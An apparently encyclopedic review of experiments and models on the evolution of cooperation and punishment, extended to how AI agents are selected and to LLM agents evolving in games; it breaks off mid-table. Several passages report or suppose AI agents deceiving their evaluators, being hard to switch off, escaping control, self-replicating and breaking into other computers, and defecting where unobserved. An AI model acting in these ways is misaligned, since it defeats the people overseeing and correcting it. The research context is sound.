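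Rand and Nowak describe a prisoner's dilemma experiment with changing partners, in which a computer labelled every player good or bad after each round. A good player who defected against a bad one stayed good. Cooperation remained high among labelled players but declined among players without labels. In a market where players could buy and sell reputations, good reputations sold for more in groups that treated good players better. But because a central computer assigned the labels, players couldn't disagree about who was good, and in theory such disagreement undermines many reputation rules.

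### Punishing free riders and contributors

In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people punish when they have nothing to gain from it. In their experiment, 240 students played a public goods game in groups of four, and no two were ever in the same group twice. A player who fined a free rider could therefore benefit only that person's future partners. Many players imposed fines anyway, and contributions rose.

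Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, took a version of this game to 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to the group's project returned 0.4 to each member. In one condition, players could then spend a token to take three from someone else. Average contributions per round in five of the cities were:

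| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In 11 cities punishment increased contributions, though the evidence was weak in some of them. In the other five it made no significant difference.

People in all 16 cities punished free riders to a fairly similar extent. The cities differed mainly in how often people punished those who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens people punished high contributors about as harshly as free riders. People tended to contribute less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90).

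Revenge seems to be part of the reason people punish contributors. Players who had just been fined punished contributors more in the next round, perhaps because they assumed that contributors had fined them. This supports the models in which defectors can also punish and punishment no longer favours cooperation. Letting everyone punish everyone is therefore risky unless people already agree on who deserves punishment.

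### When punishment pays for itself

Punishment can increase cooperation without raising average payoffs, because the losses from punishment may cancel the gains from cooperation. In *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), 104 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round. In some pairs, players could punish instead of cooperating or defecting, giving up 1 unit so that the partner lost 4. This option raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of moves when a cooperator gave up 1 unit to provide 2, and from 43% to 60% when the benefit was 3 units. Average payoffs didn't change significantly in either case.

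The more a player punished, the less they earned. In the version with the smaller benefit, none of the five highest earners ever punished. Successful players usually answered defection with defection, much like tit-for-tat players, while less successful ones imposed fines and often started feuds. But the group might not have been better off without punishment, because the top earners may have benefited from their partners' fear of fines. Punishment also adds less in a two-person game, where withholding cooperation already harms only the defector.

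The balance also depends on how long people play together. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, describes an experiment in which Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton had 207 people play a public goods game in groups of three, for either 10 or 50 rounds. Each token contributed returned half a token to every member. If everyone contributes one more token, each player therefore gains half a token, which makes it possible to estimate how much the punishment itself used up:

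| Effect of allowing punishment, in tokens per player per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Change in contributions | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Gain from those contributions | +1.8 | +4.8 |
| Actual change in earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |
| Implied loss from punishment | 6.5 | about 1.8 |

The estimate is rough, but it suggests that longer games helped because contributions rose much more and players lost less than a third as much to punishment in each round. Players who knew they would play 50 rounds contributed more and punished less from the beginning. Earnings fell sharply in the last round, when fines could no longer influence anyone's later behaviour.

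Punishment can also attract people who could have avoided it. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) presents an experiment that Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006. In each of 30 rounds, 84 players chose between a community where members could fine or reward each other and one where they couldn't. At first only 37% chose the community with sanctions, and they earned less than the others (38 units against 44) because they fined free riders heavily.

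From the fifth round on, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more than free riders in the community without them. By the last round, 93% of players had joined the community with sanctions, and its members contributed an average of 19.4 of their 20 units. The few players who remained in the other community contributed nothing.

Cooperation depended mainly on fines. Players contributed more after being fined, but not after being rewarded. In a second experiment, where the alternative community allowed only rewards, cooperation eventually fell to a low level. Rewards have to continue for as long as people cooperate, whereas fines become unnecessary once everyone contributes. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* likewise reports that fear of punishment can be as effective as punishment itself.

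Contributors who punished earned less than those who left punishment to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem. The gap shrank as fines became rare, and in the last ten rounds punishers earned only 1.3% less than other high contributors. Models that rely on conformity or competition between groups assume that the gap shrinks in this way.

So punishment recovers its cost if free riders respond to it and the group then stays together long enough. It may never recover its cost if players can't see accurately who contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that, with inaccurate information, fines of the usual size lowered earnings even in long games, presumably because some fell on people who had contributed. Much harsher fines raised cooperation enough to bring earnings back to about the level without punishment. When players saw contributions accurately, harsher fines increased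 both contributions and earnings.

Early losses may also be hard to recover from. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) let earnings carry over between rounds, so a fine could leave both players with less in later rounds. Few groups with punishment reached lasting cooperation. Most other experiments give everyone a fresh endowment each round, so this danger doesn't show up in their results. Losses also carry over in evolving populations, because a type that loses fitness early leaves fewer copies to benefit later.

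### Players on networks

Theory predicts that selection can favour cooperation on a fixed network if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, k. Rand and Nowak report that most early experiments found no more cooperation on fixed networks than among people whose positions changed every round. In these experiments, researchers assigned people to positions, and each person chose to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. In 2012, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues published one of the largest experiments, in which 1,229 people played on either a regular grid or a network with highly connected hubs. Cooperation reached the same level on both networks, and was no higher than in populations without a network.

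Several things could explain this. People often change their behaviour at random, which breaks up clusters of cooperators, and they may not copy successful neighbours the way players in the models do. They also reciprocate, but they have to treat all their neighbours alike, so they can't withhold help from a defector without hurting the cooperators around them.

Rand and Nowak offered a simpler explanation, that b/c had been too low in most of the experiments. Rand and colleagues tested this in 2014 by varying both b/c and k. Cooperation stayed high when b/c was greater than k, and declined when it wasn't or when the researchers shuffled the players. The earlier failures are therefore largely consistent with the theory, but the 2014 result doesn't prove that people followed the copying rule the theory assumes. Players who reciprocate might also find it easier to keep cooperating when the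 benefits are high and they have few neighbours.

People cooperate at lower benefit-to-cost ratios if they can choose their neighbours. In an experiment that Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis published in 2011, cooperators gave up 50 units per neighbour so that each neighbour gained 100. On a fixed network, this ratio would be high enough to sustain cooperation only if people had fewer than two neighbours each. After every round, the computer picked 30% of all pairs and let one member of each pair break their tie, or create one if none existed, so players could drop a defector without also abandoning the cooperators they knew. Cooperation held up over 11 rounds, while it declined on fixed and shuffled networks.

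### What players bring with them

People bring habits and norms to these experiments, which affect how many cooperate at the start. In the pooled studies, about a third of people cooperated at the start of their first game even when another round was impossible or too unlikely to make cooperation worthwhile. Rand and Nowak think people carry over strategies from daily life, where they often meet the same people again and care about their reputations.

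Norms seem to affect punishment too. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. This comparison can't establish the cause, but it suggests that assuming the same rules would work equally well in another population is risky. Most participants were students, so the samples from the 16 cities cover only a narrow part of each society.

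The experiments are also short. Dreber and colleagues' sessions lasted 75 minutes on average, and each person played about 79 rounds. That is long enough for people to learn which familiar strategies work well, but too short to test whether cooperation would survive thousands of generations of new strategies.

Players in these games are also never replaced by copies of the winners. In Dreber and colleagues' experiment, people who punished heavily and earned little kept playing until the end. Gürerk's players came closer to an evolving population, because they saw everyone's results after each round and could move to the more profitable community. But 63% of those who joined the community with sanctions began punishing immediately, although they would have earned slightly more by contributing without punishing. They seem to have adopted the local custom, as Henrich and Boyd's model of conformity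 assumes. If they had copied only the highest earners, the number of punishers would have fallen steadily, because punishers earned slightly less.

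## Arguments about how AI agents reproduce and are selected

People who do badly in a laboratory game keep playing until it ends, but developers can replace an AI agent that does badly with copies of a better one. Whether defection would then spread depends on who selects the agents and what they select for. Researchers have argued about this since 2023, mostly to find out whether AI systems will turn against humans. Whether AI agents would cooperate with each other is a separate question, because they could cooperate with each other and still turn against humans.

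### The case that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets Lewontin's three requirements for natural selection. AI agents differ from one another. New agents resemble old ones because developers build on earlier models, and even a model trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. Some agents also spread further than others because companies and users prefer them.

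Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it tends to spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Being useful helps an agent spread, but so does merely seeming useful or being hard to switch off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Hendrycks expects less constrained agents to generally do better, so companies under competitive pressure would adopt them even if nobody set out to build a selfish AI.

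Hendrycks then argues that the usual supports of cooperation would fail between AIs and humans. Reciprocity lasts only while humans have something to offer. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour each other, because they have more in common with other AIs than with humans. In competition between groups, all-AI groups would beat mixed ones once humans added nothing. But he thinks the same mechanisms might well work among AIs. The selfish AIs he describes could therefore cooperate in games with each other, as members of a cartel do.

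The kinship argument for cooperation among AIs is weaker than it looks, because even two AIs that share nearly all their code aren't close relatives if most other AIs share it too.

### Breeding and its limits

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's requirements too. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so many breeds are meek and obedient. They argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, whereas AI developers choose which systems to keep, make large changes on purpose and borrow improvements from competitors.

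Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated as long as humans control their reproduction. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal. Competition between companies doesn't necessarily make AI systems dangerous. Flying, for example, became safer in a competitive market because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its inner workings less well. They also agree with Hendrycks that selfish AIs could evolve if AI systems went feral, meaning that they began to copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

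Selective breeding can still produce undesirable traits. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), people select AI systems for usefulness, which favours submissiveness over a desire to dominate, but a system too eager to please may confirm its users' delusions. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour telling people what they want to hear. But an agent can please its user without cooperating with other agents, since a user might be delighted with one that takes help from other people's agents and gives none.

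Breeders can also select for deception without meaning to. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If that amount depends on ability plus whatever an AI gains by deceiving its evaluators, an AI that scores 7 for ability and 2 for deception gets more than an honest one that scores 8 for ability. Harris proves that evolution favours both ability and deception under these conditions, and suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement.

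The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least a minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Without such assumptions, fitness may not rise, because a successful AI may design worse successors. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, so it can't show whether they would cooperate.

### Breeder settings and ecosystem settings

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels distinguish two settings in which AI could evolve. In a breeder setting, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, success in an open environment determines what spreads, and human control erodes. They warn that cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear in ecosystem settings, even when the systems are very simple.

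Tierra is a closed simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, with no human setting the goals.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeders can stay in control of AI. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, animal breeders selected traits that didn't help animals escape human control. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which might help AI escape it. Imperfect control also favours AI that evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

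Boudry responded in a July 2026 comment in the same journal, and at greater length in his essay. He points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only play chess, while many AI agents can write and run other programs.

The two sides also disagree about borderline cases such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the versions that do better on programming tests are more likely to have successors. Müller and colleagues think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem setting. Boudry counts it as breeding because humans chose the tests.

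In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues don't attribute this ability to evolution, but they think it could make an ecosystem setting possible.

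In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders of dogs and crops also judged by outward traits for thousands of years. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he expects some to get loose eventually anyway. He thinks defenders would keep them in check, much as antivirus software has kept up with computer viruses. The remaining dispute is mainly about how close an ecosystem setting is and how much damage it would do.

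### Many users choosing separately

Much of the disagreement concerns models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that the process looks more like ecology than breeding because so many users, hobbyists and competitors choose what to copy. Even if a company selects for docility, others may later select for addictiveness or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders also produced dogs and crops, and that the varied tastes of the people selecting AIs make it less likely that all AIs would become selfish.

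Whether cooperation survives depends more on what users reward than on whether they choose deliberately. In a well-mixed population, each user gains by switching to an agent that defects, but if all of them switch, they all end up with nothing. This is the same result as under the replicator dynamics, even though every choice is deliberate. Selective breeding of agents protects cooperation only if someone chooses on behalf of the whole population, or if rules make defection less profitable for each user.

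People may also rely on others to choose AIs that benefit people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the human effort that keeps selection favouring such AIs. If everyone shares the benefits equally, this effort is a public good, and selection favours the humans who don't make it. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, with human users in place of punishers.

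A single developer can do better because it decides which agents meet during testing. Suppose it has a cooperative version and a defecting one, with b = 3 and c = 1. If it tests each version only against its own copies, the cooperative version scores 2 on average and the defecting one 0. If it mixes equal numbers of both, cooperators average 0.5 and defectors 1.5. A developer that keeps the higher scorer would choose cooperators after the first test and defectors after the second. William Muir did something similar to the first test when he selected whole cages of hens instead of the best individuals.

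### What gets copied

An AI agent has several parts that can spread separately. These include its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets from whoever runs it).

| What spreads | How | Who mainly selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers run more instances, or train new models from old ones | Developers and their customers |
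| System prompts, memories and tools | Users and companies reuse what works | Whoever runs the agent |
| Products | More customers sign up | Customers, who also consider price and quality |
| Firms' methods | Competitors imitate them or hire the people who know them | Managers and investors |

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose looking for selection in the whole system around a model, including its prompts, memories and tools. They would check whether an agent can create new instances, whether changes persist in them, and whether something favours some variants over others. Boudry instead quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". The two views fit different stages of the process, since a developer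 may select weights during training, while users later select among prompts that all run on the same weights.

Selection may therefore favour cooperation in one part of an agent and defection in another. For example, a developer might train a model to be helpful to everyone, while users spread a prompt instructing it to give nothing to other people's agents. If customers choose a product mainly for its price, its behaviour towards other agents will spread with it, whether or not that behaviour is profitable.

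Selection also requires successors to resemble their predecessors. Copying weights preserves behaviour almost perfectly, but Harris expects that advanced AIs may design successors that have little in common with them after a single generation. A cooperative model's success would then do little to spread cooperation.

### The theory in AI terms

The main quantities in the theory have rough equivalents among AI agents:

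| In the theory | Among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Fitness | How many instances people run, and how much of an agent's behaviour carries over into later ones |
| Cost (c) and benefit (b) | The money, time or computing power that one side gives up and the value that the other gains |
| Intensity of selection (β) | How strongly differences in payoff affect which agents people keep |
| Mutation | New prompts, further training and new releases |
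| Assortment (r) | How much likelier a cooperative agent is than a defecting one to deal with a cooperative agent |
| Continuation probability (w) | The chance that the same two agents deal with each other again |
| Knowledge of records (q) | The chance that an agent knows how its partner has behaved |
| Number of neighbours (k) | How many other agents each one regularly deals with |
| Cost of faking a tag (F) | What it takes to obtain or imitate a trusted account or credential |

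A payoff affects selection only if it influences what people copy. If a company never checks how much its agents give away, helping may be expensive for the company without lowering the agents' fitness. A company that rewarded its agents for every small saving would select strongly against helping outsiders.

In Traulsen and Nowak's model of competing groups, a defector has to spread through its group one offspring at a time. For AI agents, the groups could be teams of agents or whole firms. If a developer updates all its agents at once, no single defecting copy can displace the rest, but a bad update can turn the whole group into defectors at the same time.

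### Copying alone does not create assortment

If partners meet at random, a cooperative model helps each defector as often as it helps each copy of itself, however widely it is copied. Suppose it runs 60% of the agents in a market and the other 40% are defectors. Cooperators and defectors both meet the cooperative model 60% of the time, so the difference between the two rates, r, is zero, and defectors still do better.

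Shared weights don't help either if they don't determine behaviour. Suppose every agent runs the same model, but only 60% of users tell it to cooperate. Every agent then meets only agents with the same weights, but r is still zero.

Something has to bring cooperators together, and companies might do this unintentionally if each runs a single model and many of its agents' interactions are with one another. If 40% of every agent's interactions are with agents of its own type and the rest are random, r is 0.4. Cooperators then earn 1.28 and defectors 1.08.

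Agents could also recognize partners and help only those that seem cooperative. Suppose a cooperative agent recognizes other cooperators 90% of the time but sometimes mistakes a defector for one. How many such mistakes it can afford depends on how common its type is:

| Cooperators' share of the market | Cooperators do better if they mistake |
|---|---|
| 60% | fewer than 49% of defectors |
| 1% | fewer than 1.8% of defectors |

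An established cooperative model could therefore survive even if it recognized other cooperators only crudely, but a new one would need to recognize them very accurately. Programs that read each other's source code could in theory recognize cooperators almost perfectly, but companies may be unwilling to reveal their weights and prompts, and a model's behaviour is hard to predict from its weights anyway.

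Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents track changes to prompts, memories, tools and models, and give each variant a revocable digital signature. These are some of the records that recognition would require. They don't test the proposal in their letter. A signature can show who approved a variant, but not that the variant cooperates or, on its own, that it is the one choosing the moves. A verified identity is therefore useful mainly if it leads to a reliable record of the agent's behavior.

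### Retraining as forgetting

Repeated meetings can sustain cooperation only if the past affects what happens next. Suppose two agents meet again with probability w, but before each further meeting there is a probability ρ that a developer retrains the partner and it then ignores the past. A retrained tit-for-tat player starts over by cooperating, so a defector can exploit it again. Tit-for-tat resists defectors when

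w(1 − ρ) > c/b.

With w = 0.9 and c/b = 1/3, ρ has to stay below about 0.63. That may seem easy to achieve, but cooperation becomes harder to establish well before this limit. Two tit-for-tat players still earn 20 from each other on average, while the other figures change as follows:

| Chance of retraining before the next meeting (ρ) | A defector earns from a tit-for-tat player | Share tit-for-tat needs to outdo defectors |
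|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 21.9 | never enough |

ρ depends on how often the agents meet and how often developers replace their models. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a partner that returns once a month finds a new model about one time in six, and a partner that returns every three months finds a new model half the time. Agents that trade every minute would almost never encounter a replacement.

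Retraining does not always erase information about past interactions, because the new model can read records that the old one left. An agent that starts every conversation without any record of earlier ones loses this information even without retraining. For such an agent ρ is effectively 1, and reciprocity can't work however often the same two agents meet. Stored memories may therefore matter more for reciprocity than how long a model stays in use.

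The same problem affects reputation. If retraining or a change of name erases a defector's record with probability ρ before each meeting, and others cooperate with newcomers, the condition q > c/b becomes q(1 − ρ) > c/b. If c/b is 1/3 and agents know half of all records, defectors do better once ρ exceeds 1/3. Keeping the record under the same product name avoids this but can make the record misleading, because a reformed model may inherit its predecessor's bad reputation, or a new defector may benefit from a good one.

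### Traits that cross between lineages

Retraining can also spread a trait from one family of models to another. Developers may train on text that includes other models' output, or copy a competitor's methods. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when lineages mix like this, because a model's success no longer benefits only its own descendants.

Mixing can help or harm cooperation. If developers train on the records of agents that did well because cooperators helped them, they might also copy the helpers' behaviour, much as people do in Cohen and colleagues' model. But mixing also makes lineages more alike, which reduces assortment. Suppose two families of models are equally common, and agents deal only with their own family. If 90% of agents cooperate in one family and 10% in the other, cooperators meet cooperators 82% of the time and defectors meet cooperators 18% of the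 time. The difference between these rates, r, is 0.64, so cooperation is favoured at b = 3 and c = 1.

If each family's next release takes a quarter of its behaviour from the other, the shares of cooperators become 70% and 30%. Half of all agents still cooperate, but r drops to 0.16, below the 1/3 that cooperation needs. A trait that reaches every lineage at once could make all agents cooperate for a while, but it would leave r at zero, and a later defecting variant could spread.

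### Punishing one copy

A fine on one copy of an agent may barely affect the others. Suppose a defecting version has 1,000 copies, each of which saves 1 by refusing to help. If someone fines one copy 50, the version's average payoff falls by only 0.05. Fines must total more than 1,000 before the version as a whole loses by defecting. Deleting the copy does little more, because the developer can start another.

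The penalty is much larger if others treat all copies as one. If a single refusal leads everyone else to stop helping that version, each of the 1,000 copies loses the 3 it would otherwise receive. But this works only if the copies behave alike. If some users tell their copies to cooperate and others tell theirs to defect, both kinds lose the same amount. The boycott then gives users no reason to prefer the cooperative prompt, although it does give the developer a reason to change the model.

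A developer can also use one copy's punishment to retrain all the others, which has no equivalent in ordinary genetic inheritance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares selection alone with a process in which offspring inherit what their parents learned. When the successful type starts out rare, selection alone can be extremely slow, and inherited learning speeds up adaptation if the learning is effective enough. What the copies learn depends on what the developer rewards. If the developer rewards only the absence of fines, the copies may learn to stop defecting or to defect where nobody is checking.

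## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

Since 2024, researchers have tested some of these arguments by letting language-model agents play games for payoffs and copying the agents that do well. The results range from stable cooperation to almost complete defection.

### Advice passed down through generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents, all using the same model, started with 10 units of a resource each and played 12 rounds in random pairs. In each pair, one agent could give units to the other, who received twice as many. No two agents met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. But a donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

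After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents replaced the rest, and each read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing its own strategy. This continued for ten generations, and the researchers ran the experiment five times with each model.

Average final resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the share of resources that agents gave away grew by an average of 4.35% per generation with Claude and shrank by 1.65% with GPT-4o. Final resources exaggerate differences in giving because gifts compound. Agents end with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gives everything, but only about 390 if everyone always gives half.

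Even Claude's agents failed to build up cooperation in two of the five runs. In those runs the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population ends up defecting if its initial cooperation is below some threshold. That would fit the theory, in which reciprocators need a minimum share of the population to do better than defectors. But with only five runs, there would be a one in ten chance of the two least generous starts being the two failures even if initial generosity made no difference.

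Selection may not be the main reason for the trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The way each model rewrote advice may therefore have shifted its population in one direction, whichever agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility, but they didn't run a version without selection to test it.

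When donors could also punish, by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's, average resources rose among Claude agents but fell sharply among Gemini agents. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, compared with 14% for Gemini agents.

All three models are now out of date, so their ranking matters less than how much the results differed under the same selection rule. In all these runs, agents interacted only with others using the same model. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating, which proved "catastrophic in hostile environments".

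### Written strategies in long games

In May 2026 Zúñiga Bolívar tested four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into code. It did this under three styles of prompt, making 12 cases across the four models. One style described the game directly, another disguised it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third asked the model to criticize and revise its first attempt.

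The strategies played each other for 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. In the Moran process that followed, each of the 12 agents had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy with that attitude for every match. Attitudes spread according to their payoffs until all 12 agents had the same one.

When the population started with four agents of each attitude and none made errors, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 cases and neutral agents in the other two. This count overstates the advantage of cooperative agents over neutral ones, because neutral strategies also cooperate most of the time. Claude's neutral and cooperative strategies, for example, cooperated with each other in 99% of moves, so which of them won was largely luck.

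The number of cases in which cooperative agents win most often can change with the model used to translate strategies into code. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up published in August, tested four Chinese models and had a single outside model translate all their strategies. Cooperative agents were the most frequent winners in only 6 of 12 cases, but the number rose to 9 when a different model translated about a tenth of the strategies. In every case that changed, the most frequent winner switched between cooperative and neutral agents. The share of runs won by aggressive agents changed by at most four percentage points.

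How often aggressive agents take over is therefore the better measure. If payoffs made no difference, they would win in proportion to their starting share, which is 33% of runs if they start as four of the 12 agents and 67% if they start as eight. The May results were:

| Aggressive agents at the start | Moves that went wrong | Aggressive wins expected by chance | Average of the 12 cases | Range |
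|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | none | 33% | 13% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% | 33% | 29% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | none | 67% | 42% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 67% | 65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression in every case, even when aggressive agents started as the majority. With errors and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents won on average about as often as they would by chance, so errors removed most of the cooperators' advantage. The May paper's text lists two cases in which aggressive agents won more than 67% of runs, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its table includes a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70%. The Chinese models did slightly worse under the same conditions, with aggressive agents winning 55–80% of runs, and more than 67% in six cases.

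Cooperators had a large built-in advantage in the version without errors, because 1,000 rounds give reciprocity plenty of time to benefit them. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat players would do better than constant defectors even if they made up only about one in 2,000 of a large population. Agents that often change partners or lose their memories between meetings would not have this advantage.

A win for "aggressive" agents also doesn't always mean that defection won. In games without errors, Claude's original aggressive strategies earned only 1 point per round against each other, which is the payoff for constant mutual defection. After Claude revised them, they earned 2.43, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. When eight of the 12 starting agents were aggressive, the revised strategies took over in 59% of runs without errors, compared with 12% for the originals. Zúñiga Bolívar warns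 that asking a model to refine its strategies may make aggression more successful. The strategies labelled "aggressive" did become more successful after revision, but this seems to be partly because they cooperated more.

### Imitation in anonymous groups

Cooperation did much worse when agents played in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Richard Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and a prompt that told the assistant to favour either the group or the user. The assistant then played a strategy that the model had written in advance for that prompt.

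The assistants played 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, contributions to a shared pot doubled in value. In the collective-risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third game, players harvested a resource that regrew only if enough of them held back.

After each generation, users could copy a random peer's model and prompt under the Fermi rule. Selection was gentle, because even the largest possible difference in payoff led to copying only 73% of the time. But it continued for 2,000 generations. The average results at the end were:

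| Game | Share using group-minded prompts, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is scaled from 0%, the lowest total payoff the game allows, to 100%, the highest. Without selection, group-minded prompts would make up half the population on average. Compared with that baseline, selection clearly favoured them in only one of the games with small groups and in none of the large groups.

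This is partly because players in larger groups get back less of what they contribute. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but about 0.03 in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues think that competition between groups helped group-minded assistants in the smaller groups, because some groups of four consist entirely of them and earn more than the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because in random groups contributors receive on average no more from others than free riders do, and here each contributor also loses half of what it contributes. Repeated rounds probably made the difference. Many of the strategies keep contributing only if enough others contributed in the last round, so contributors can benefit for most of the game when enough others contribute, and otherwise soon stop contributing and losing.

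Such conditional strategies work less well in large anonymous groups. Players saw only how many of the others had cooperated in the last round, so they couldn't single out a defector or take its reputation into account. Claude's most typical group-minded strategy for the public goods game always contributes if at least half the other players did so in the previous round. In a group of four, two defectors are enough to make the others start holding back. In a group of 64, it takes 32, so a few defectors can free-ride without any response. Because all the groups were anonymous, the experiment shows the effect of group size but not how much identifying defectors would help.

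Some failures came from poor coordination rather than selection. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 in which every assistant used a group-minded Gemini strategy reached only 50% of the possible welfare. In small groups, however, Gemini's selfish strategies managed the resource fairly well, which helps explain how welfare reached 91% when only 56% of users had group-minded prompts.

Another experiment points to the same difference between pairs and groups. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave a small Google model, Gemma 3, a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. They measured each persona's payoffs in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with occasional errors, and used the replicator dynamics to calculate which would spread. Without messages, a population of deceivers could resist the other two personas in 26%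 of resampled estimates. When players could send messages, selection eliminated deceivers, and a benevolent population was stable in 70% of the estimates. Messages let honest players explain accidental defections, and players could stop cooperating with a partner who lied.

In groups of four that maintained a shared resource, messages helped the deceiver instead. A single deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round with messages and 3.76 without, while each benevolent agent earned 1.38 with messages and 2.14 without. The benevolent agents couldn't exclude the deceiver from the resource, so if they had stopped working, they would have hurt one another too. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared payoffs in these groups but didn't simulate how the personas would spread.

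### Selection that no agent knows about

Vallinder and Hughes told their agents that only the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could plan for it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) prevented such planning by never letting their agents learn how they were paid, whether their answers were right or that they could go bankrupt. The 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. They solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds.

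Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, while the other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents, had Claude write a variation of its prompt, and gave it to a new agent. In either market, an agent that kept performing at the first round's average would lose about 210 units per round and go bankrupt in the fifth round.

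Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version with no payments, in which they replaced two random agents per round with rewritten copies of other random agents. The averages over ten runs were:

| | Correct answers, first round | Last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Last round |
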